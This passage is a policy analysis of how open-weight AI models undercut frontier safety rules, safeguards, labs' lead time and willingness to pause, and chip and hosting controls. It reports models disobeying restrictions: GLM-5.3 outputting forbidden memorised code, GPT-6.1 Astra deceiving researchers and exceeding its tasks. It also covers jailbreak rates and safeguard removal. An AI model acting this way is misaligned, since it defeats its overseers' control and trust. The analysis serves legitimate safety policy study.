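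A frontier lab would stay above a $500 million revenue threshold even if it lost most of its business. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $67 billion, would have to lose more than 99% of it to fall below that level. An open developer that took business from the labs could grow past the threshold and come under the rules, if it also met the computation test. However, hosting companies collect much of the money from open models, so a model could handle a large part of the world's AI work while its developer earned less than $500 million.

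| Rule | Effect of diffusion | Effect of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold (EU, California, New York) | Severe: dangerous abilities appear below the line | Small, unless labs stop training large models |
| Revenue test (California, New York) | Misses capable developers that earn little | Labs stay covered, and some open developers may become covered |
| Spending on AI research (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Misses developers that copy cheaply | Labs stay covered unless they cut research drastically |
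| White House Accord | Does not cover open models from companies that did not sign | Covers a shrinking share of AI use, and signatories may resent the cost |

The Accord is the most exposed to displacement because the companies can leave it. Members have to pay for auditors and monitoring teams, and competitors outside the Accord don't, but the expense is small compared with training, so a lab probably wouldn't leave just to save money. It would have a stronger reason to leave if an auditor's findings delayed a release while Moonshot's next model was taking its customers.

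## Safeguards that need the developer to hold the model

Frontier AI laws and the White House Accord mostly push labs to look for dangerous abilities. A lab that finds one usually still releases the model and relies on safeguards to prevent misuse. Most of these safeguards run on the lab's own servers, so they work only while the lab alone holds the weights.

### What only a closed developer can do

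| Action | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | The developer can screen requests and answers | The developer sees only the customers who use its own servers |
| Close accounts | The user loses the model | The user can run a copy |
| Reserve risky abilities for approved users | The developer can sell everyone else a restricted version | Everyone downloads the same file |
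| Fix a fault | One change reaches every customer | Each user chooses whether to install the fix |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off | Existing copies keep working |

Anthropic relies on this kind of control for its newest models. According to the company's announcement in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could run the model without Fable's safeguards. OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its strongest models for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

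Labs need to monitor accounts because refusals sometimes fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into helping with something forbidden) that sought help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who made eight attempts would still have about an even chance of getting at least one past Astra, if the attempts were independent. But OpenAI can see the failed attempts, and applies stricter refusals and closer monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. Nobody sees the failed attempts of someone who runs an open model on their own computers.

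Closed models are also misused. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI to plan attacks, and that most of the models they use are closed. The developer of a closed model can at least cut off such users once it finds them.

A fault in GLM-5.3 shows why it matters who can repair a model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security firm Irregular told the model not to output code it had memorised. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output the code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom, and each organisation that runs GLM-5.3 has to do this check itself.

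Customers don't always want a developer to have this much control. AISI lists the provider's inability to change or retire open models as one of their benefits. Foreign customers who briefly lost access to Claude Fable 5 would probably agree.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues add that companies building products on an open model inherit its flaws, and that attackers can study the model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

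Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals that its developer built in. With recent Chinese models, attackers may not need to. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic ran these tests on a competitor's model, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. Refusals barely impeded AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when AISI and CAISI tested it, according to NIST.

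A developer also has to judge a model's dangers before release, with the testing methods available at the time. People may later make the model much more capable by giving it better tools or more training. If it turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model but can only warn people about an open one.

Theft could put a closed developer in the same position. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would have the strongest model available without its safeguards. Labs could make some security improvements quickly, but securing their hardware supply chain would probably take years.

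### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in closed models and when it becomes widely available. Defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have the same tools. Because open models follow closed ones with a fairly steady lag, defenders can estimate when a buffer will end and then check the estimate.

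Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, and AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, based on comparisons with closed models older than Mythos Preview. At that lag, an open model should have reached Mythos Preview's level between early August and early November.

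| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts | 3.5 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights | 3.6 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 4.7 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6.9 |

The first success by an open model came slightly early, but K3 was weaker than Mythos Preview overall. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never took full control of its target, while the best closed models did so about half the time. K3's one success may also have been partly luck, since a model that finishes the network 5% of the time has about a 40% chance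 of finishing it at least once in ten attempts.

GLM-5.3 is better evidence, and its weights came out within the predicted period. Fasano and colleagues compared its ability to build complete attacks with Mythos Preview's. Irregular also tested it on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. By November K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview, so the estimate of four to seven months held.

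The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company's network. NIST notes that it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its designers left deliberately. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI had switched off both models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended.

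OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the late summer or autumn of 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model should be able to break into Zero Energy between the start and early summer of 2027. K3.1 Pro probably can't do it yet, since it is roughly level with the closed models of June, and OpenAI's best model in July was GPT-5.6 Sol. As the estimate predicts, only OpenAI's models had solved the network by 1 December.

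### How much of the buffer defenders can use

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Software companies must then write fixes, and users must install them. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in hospital software 60 days after getting the model, the software company takes 30 days to write a fix, and a hospital takes 45 days to install it. The hospital is protected from that flaw after 135 days, about a week before the release of GLM-5.3's weights but more than three weeks after the deadline for releasing Kimi K3's.

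Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's public code before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaws. A fix that would once have made users safer can now put those who update slowly in more danger for a while. Defenders who use the buffer to find flaws will gain much less if they don't also shorten the time it takes to install fixes.

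SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects by August. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium severity or worse, and some were about 40 years old. Four months of Glasswing had evidently left many flaws for the next strong model to find, though Z.ai may have searched different software.

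### Safer ways to release weights

Developers can reduce the danger by never teaching the model dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data they used to train small language models. The models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge afterwards, but could still use it when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times better than defences added after training, but that it may also remove useful abilities.

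Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A model can be a good programmer without knowing how to make a pathogen, but finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Z.ai could have prevented that only by leaving out ordinary open-source code, which would have made the model much less useful to programmers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

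Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a malicious user could achieve with them. It retrained versions of the models for harmful purposes and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is a sensible test because it measures what a model can do after an attacker has modified it, but the result depends on how hard and how skilfully the developer tried. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers still can't reliably measure how well such protections would hold up against real attackers.

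Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and gave selected security companies early access, but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It then published the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which puts almost no limits on use. The delay showed that a Chinese open developer was willing to postpone a release because of a model's hacking ability, but it lengthened the buffer by only about a tenth.

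Z.ai also described several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen report that critics say these are harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model. The trained refusals come with the weights, but screening and monitoring run separately, so a person who downloads GLM-5.3 can leave them out.

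A developer can also keep its strongest model closed and publish a weaker one, as Meta did in October. This is the most reliable of the current methods, because nobody can misuse an ability that the published model doesn't have. But it makes the open release much less attractive to users who want the best model.

### How much does one more open model add?

People who defend open releases argue that the comparison so far is unfair, because attackers already have other tools. Bengio and colleagues define a model's marginal risk as the risk its release adds to that already created by existing models and other technologies. If a criminal can hire a skilled hacker, trick a closed model or download last month's open model, a new release may add very little risk.

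In some cases, there is good evidence that similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the flaws that Mythos finds without such a model. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, claims that its software beat Mythos in several tests. When Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, four publicly released closed models had already done so. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts with their safeguards off.

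Well-protected targets also still withstand much stronger models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges Irregular rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. An organisation whose systems withstand the best closed model has little to fear from an open one six months behind.

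Defenders benefit from open models too. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to find their own weaknesses, and Z.ai launched a scanning service alongside the model. Z.ai argued that advanced tools should not belong only to the partners of a few closed labs, because small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software also need them. Price matters to these groups, and on tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company can also scan its code with an open model without showing that code to anyone.

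The main difficulty with marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total rise is 63%, although no single release looks serious. Bengio and colleagues make the same point without numbers. Measuring marginal risk also lets each developer treat everyone else's releases as given. Moonshot could truthfully have said in November that K3.1 Pro added little to what GLM-5.3 already allowed, and Z.ai will be able to use K3.1 Pro to justify its next model in the same way.

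Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks AI will affect criminal hacking mainly by helping with many tasks at once, which a count of the flaws a model can find doesn't measure. Criminal hacking is an industry, with brokers who sell access to networks and markets for attack software, and no single task holds it back. An agent that helps with many of these tasks could let a few people run teams of hacking agents against many victims. With an open model they could do this privately, whereas using Claude would risk detection.

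Large companies defending their systems could already buy closed models or apply for restricted ones, so an open model gives them mostly lower prices and privacy. Small defensive teams that the labs' vetting leaves out gain the most. Attackers gain a model without the supervision that came with every closed model of similar strength. The marginal-risk argument is therefore convincing for an open model that trails others already available, but weak for the first open model to reach a new level. It is weak for the release of GLM-5.3, which CAISI judged the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

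### No customer has to leave

All of these losses come from diffusion. Publishing GLM-5.3 for download was enough to give attackers an unsupervised model, even if Z.ai won none of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could not restore its safeguards by winning customers back, since everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.

Attackers also use far too few tokens to affect market shares. AISI allowed each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, which would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A thousand attempts at that limit would use 100 billion tokens, or 0.04% of what OpenRouter handled in one week of November. If the attackers ran the model on their own computers, the attempts would not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

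Customers who move to an open model on a hosting company's servers lose the lab's supervision and get whatever supervision the host provides. Most are ordinary businesses, such as Lindy and Coinbase, that the safeguards were not aimed at.

Safeguards can push users to open models. A small security team that Anthropic won't approve for Mythos, or a legitimate researcher whose requests Fable keeps refusing, can do much of the same work with GLM-5.3. The labs could keep these customers by approving more people or refusing fewer requests, but that would make their models easier to misuse.

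## Lead time and the willingness to hold back

Some people who plan for advanced AI hope that a careful company will be ahead when the technology becomes dangerous, and that it will slow down and use its lead to test its systems and make them safer. Cheap open models could undermine this plan. The more closely they follow the leader, the less time it has for this work, and if they take its customers, it may be less willing to slow down.

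### Plans that depend on a lead

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, sorts such plans by how much political will they need. The plans address misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first four of the five plans are below. The fifth, Plan E, assumes even less will than Plan D.

| Plan | Who acts | What they have to work with |
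|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years of slow, controlled progress |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that offers little support | A limited amount of computing power |

Plan C relies most directly on the leading lab. The lab would use up its lead addressing misalignment and then quickly hand much of the work over to AI systems, perhaps in a makeshift way.

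Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says safe AI development needs progress in safety research, good evaluation of risks, and the ability to hold back, which his *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) calls capability restraint. His earlier essay *AI for AI safety* argued that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If he is right, a pause is worth more once the models are good enough to help with that research.

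In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can deceive people and attack computer networks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

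A company can use its lead only once, so it also has to decide when to use it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that a leader following Plan C should probably accept some risk of losing control in the earlier stages, to leave more time to make the handover safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given safety reasons for wanting to be in front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly argued that safety advocacy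 alone would not be enough and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge.

Hiring probably gives Anthropic little influence over Moonshot or Z.ai, because they don't compete with it for most of their staff. They can still adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

### How long the leader can wait

If the leader stops improving its models while a follower continues at its usual speed, the leader can pause for at most the length of its lead before the follower catches up. A sensible leader would resume sooner, to keep some of its lead for the next danger. If it wanted to stay two months ahead, it could pause for two months with a four-month lead, or six months with an eight-month lead.

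These leads are close to the measured lags of open models, but the nearest rival is often another closed lab. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would probably catch up before Moonshot did. The lag of open models limits how long a lab can hold back only if the American labs stop together.

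Followers may also slow down when the leader does, because part of their speed comes from copying. A simple model gives an idea of how much this helps. Measure the gap in months of progress at the leader's usual pace. Suppose the follower's own research moves it forward at a fraction r of that pace, and that copying adds an amount proportional to the gap, since a developer far behind has more to copy. While the leader keeps moving, the gap settles at L, where copying supplies the missing 1 − r. Copying therefore adds (1 − r)/L for each month of gap. Once the leader stops, the gap g shrinks at a rate of r + g(1 − r)/L, and it reaches zero after

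T = L × ln(1/r) / (1 − r)

months.

| Follower's own pace (r) | Time to catch up from four months behind | Time to catch up from eight months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from copying) | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 0.5 | 5.5 months | 11.1 months |
| 0.25 | 7.4 months | 14.8 months |
| 0.1 | 10.2 months | 20.5 months |

Nobody has measured r. Nathan Lambert thinks constant distillation explains much of how open models keep up, which suggests r is well below 1, but he also thinks distillation is becoming less important, which suggests r is rising. If r is about a half, copying lengthens the usable pause by roughly 40%. The year or two that Amodei wants is possible only if the lead is eight months and followers depend heavily on copying.

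The leader can gain more time by holding back a model it has already trained. Competitors can't distil a model that nobody outside the lab can use, so they have to close that part of the gap at their own pace. Three months of unreleased progress would take them another six months to match if r is a half.

This assumes that every leading lab holds back. One lab's pause would hardly slow the followers if another lab kept selling access to models they could learn from, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

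RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese developers have begun to fall behind as a result. Measurements so far show little sign of this. In December, AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had stayed broadly the same.

### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

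News reports described the decision differently. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a training delay, as Amodei did. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A pause in releases would take away followers' next teacher model at once, but a delay in pretraining would do so only months later, when the model would have been ready.

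The delay probably did little to postpone dangerous abilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that a six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. By this estimate, Anthropic also gave up very little of its lead. Six weeks could still be enough to make its weights harder to steal, which was one of Anthropic's aims.

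Amodei's essay also proposes a waiting period during which a lab could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
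|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the AI Futures Project's median estimates, and the group stresses how uncertain they are for the longer period. A two-month delay would use up half of a four-month lead, and a five-month delay would be longer than the lead itself.

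Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause research soon and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. He and Amodei agree that a lead of six to 12 months is useful. They disagree about whether it is close to enough, which depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be.

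### Promises that depend on competitors

A lab's safety policy can make its willingness to wait depend on what its rivals do. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that if one developer paused and others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". It separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

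Two of its commitments involve delaying "highly capable" models. The term covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, roughly doubling its speed.

The first commitment applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as significant. An open model four months behind could plausibly end the commitment, as could a model from OpenAI.

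Under the second commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, it will delay its own models until its safety measures are at least as good as theirs. A developer that published the weights of a highly capable model would find it very hard to make that argument, because anyone could remove the model's safeguards. A single open release at that level would therefore probably free Anthropic from the commitment, even if Anthropic lost no customers to it.

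The policy has other restraints. If Anthropic decides that the risk across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it has to publish its reasoning about competitors and explain what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the two commitments don't cover. The November delay was voluntary in that the policy did not appear to require it.

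Other labs have written similar conditions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first check that the risk had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework update that one company's security measures lose much of their value if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

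These conditions are reasonable for a single company, because a lab that stops while everyone else continues may give up its influence and prevent very little harm. But they become weaker as more developers reach the frontier, since each new developer is another possible reason to stop waiting. When rivals are careless, a careful leader can keep only the first of Anthropic's two commitments, and only while it is still ahead.

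### Would cheaper rivals make the labs less patient?

Cheap rivals could leave a lab with less money for safety work. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026. If competition forced it to cut prices by 10% and its sales volume and costs stayed the same, it would lose nearly all of that profit. It would then have to raise more money or cut spending, and safety research that earns nothing would be an obvious candidate. It would also find it harder to set aside chips for such research when customers would pay to use them.

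Waiting to release a model also costs money. In the OpenRouter data that Zhang and colleagues studied, the median frontier version lost half its share of revenue in 12 weeks. At a steady rate, it would lose about 29% in six weeks, and a lab that delays its next version has nothing newer to win those customers back. Most of this pressure probably comes from other closed labs, and OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily. But an open model that arrives during the delay makes it more expensive.

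OpenAI faced a test of its willingness to hold back in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help. In internal tests, though, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet its safety standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

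OpenAI held its model back even while open models were quickly gaining token share, so the growth of cheap rivals had not made restraint impossible.

The decision was easier than some that labs may face. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, particularly for the companies that pay OpenAI the most. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, and its next version arrived only about a month after the planned date. A harder case would be a model that works very well for customers but gives criminals a dangerous new ability. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. This restricted release is better evidence that a lab will give up sales, though Anthropic could keep selling its other models.

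Investors don't always punish caution either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. One day's trading proves little, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. But if large customers stay with frontier labs because they trust them, as Taboga suggests, competition from cheap models may give the labs a reason to be seen as careful, though less reason to spend money on precautions that customers can't see.

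### Agreements among a few firms

A leader can wait longer if its closest rivals wait too. Amodei's September essay therefore proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check that it kept its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this and has since begun working with such evaluators. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

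Amodei published the essay on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and the plaintiffs say that the leaders agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have made them, which gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

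According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to a private agreement, not to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The companies could avoid much of the legal risk if the government set the pace of development itself. The White House Accord, signed later that month, commits them to monitoring and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop new models.

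Cheap open models could weaken both a joint slowdown and the antitrust lawsuit against it. If subscribers can switch to a Kimi model that keeps improving, a slowdown by four companies can do them less harm. A court might never consider this, because American courts can condemn some agreements between competitors without measuring their effects.

Economists have a standard account of why agreements break down as the number of firms grows. Suppose n firms agree to limit competition and share the profit equally, so that each gets 1/n of it every year. A firm that breaks the agreement takes all the profit for one year, after which competition leaves nothing for anyone. Let δ be the value a firm puts on a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar now. Keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 1, so the firm keeps it only if

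δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three firms, δ has to be at least 0.67, and with the four companies in the lawsuit, at least 0.75. If the agreement had to include Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as well, there would be ten firms and the minimum would be 0.9. Falling revenue would also make a company more likely to break the agreement, because a company that may run out of money soon cares less about future profit.

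Economists built this model for prices, and an agreement on the pace of AI would be harder to keep in some ways and easier in others. Breaking it is more tempting because it might bring a lasting technical lead instead of one year of higher profits. Compliance is also harder to check, since customers can see a price but not a training run, and Amodei's evaluators would help only at companies that let them in. But executives who believe that rushing could cause a catastrophe have a reason to keep their word that a price-fixing cartel lacks.

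Some agreements can work without every developer. If open models are four months behind and keep improving at their usual pace, the leading American labs could stop together for three months and still be ahead. A handful of companies could manage that, if the law allowed it. For the year or two that Amodei would like, Chinese developers would probably have to slow down too, either because they had less to copy or because their government had agreed to it.

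## Controls that do not depend on a few developers

If many companies can build a strong model, a government can still try to control the chips that train it, the computers that run it, or the publication of its weights. It can also protect the hospitals, banks and laboratories that attackers would target, without restricting the model itself.

### Chips

Training a strong model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies make and inspectors can find. The United States limits sales of the best ones to China, but a Chinese developer could still rent time on American chips in someone else's data centre abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule against this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes its main parts:

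- It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to data centres in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China.
- Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must check whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, because Commerce thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on.

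John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

The formula for ageing thresholds gives a rough estimate of how much lead the rule could protect. If the rule halved the computation available to Chinese developers and methods improved threefold a year, the developers would need log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 years, or nearly eight months, to make up the loss. But the same formula gave a gap of 2.2 years between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, when the true gap was less than six months. Reducing the eight months in the same proportion gives a delay of about two months. The delay will be shorter if Chinese developers rent only a small part of their computing abroad.

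The rule also depends on honest paperwork in many countries. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and some of those chips may have gone to China. China is also building its own AI chip industry, and American export rules can slow that work but can't require licenses for the chips it produces.

Chip controls may even encourage open releases. Graham Webster of Stanford University, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), gives the shortage of chips as one reason Chinese start-ups publish their weights, since they struggle to serve their users and train the next model at the same time. Moonshot AI, for example, had to turn away subscribers after announcing Kimi K3. A start-up with plenty of chips would find it easier to keep its model closed and sell all the access itself.

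### Hosts

Most users rent the largest open models from a hosting company because, as Webster notes, running one at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A government could therefore require hosts to do much of the monitoring that a closed lab does. The Commerce rule already makes data centres investigate who owns their customers, and checking what those customers do with a model would go further.

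A careful attacker can get around such a rule in several ways. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests to many hosts, and the attacker needs only one of them, in one country, to skip the checks. An attacker can also rent a bare server and load the weights onto it. The cloud company then knows that somebody has rented the server, but not what the model is doing. Some honest customers chose open models for privacy, so they would have a reason to prefer the host that checks least.

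Many open models are also small enough to run without any host. The table assumes four bits per parameter, as Moonshot uses for K3.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for one copy | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller OpenAI open model | 20 billion | 10 gigabytes | A laptop |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 35 billion | 18 gigabytes | One consumer graphics card |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 gigabytes | One high-end desktop computer |
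| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 gigabytes | Two high-end desktops, by Meta's account |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | A data-centre server |

GLM-5.3 is the most worrying model in the table. It can build complete cyberattacks, and a single Mac Studio with half a terabyte of memory could hold three compressed copies of it. It would run slowly there, and compression might reduce its abilities somewhat, but an attacker with a few weeks to spare could tolerate both.

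Host checks would therefore work for only a limited time on each new ability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, host checks can cover most use of a new ability for about a year. The first open model of any size has the ability sooner, after four to seven months, so the checks are worth having for the extra time, mainly against attackers who lack money or skill.

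### Graded release

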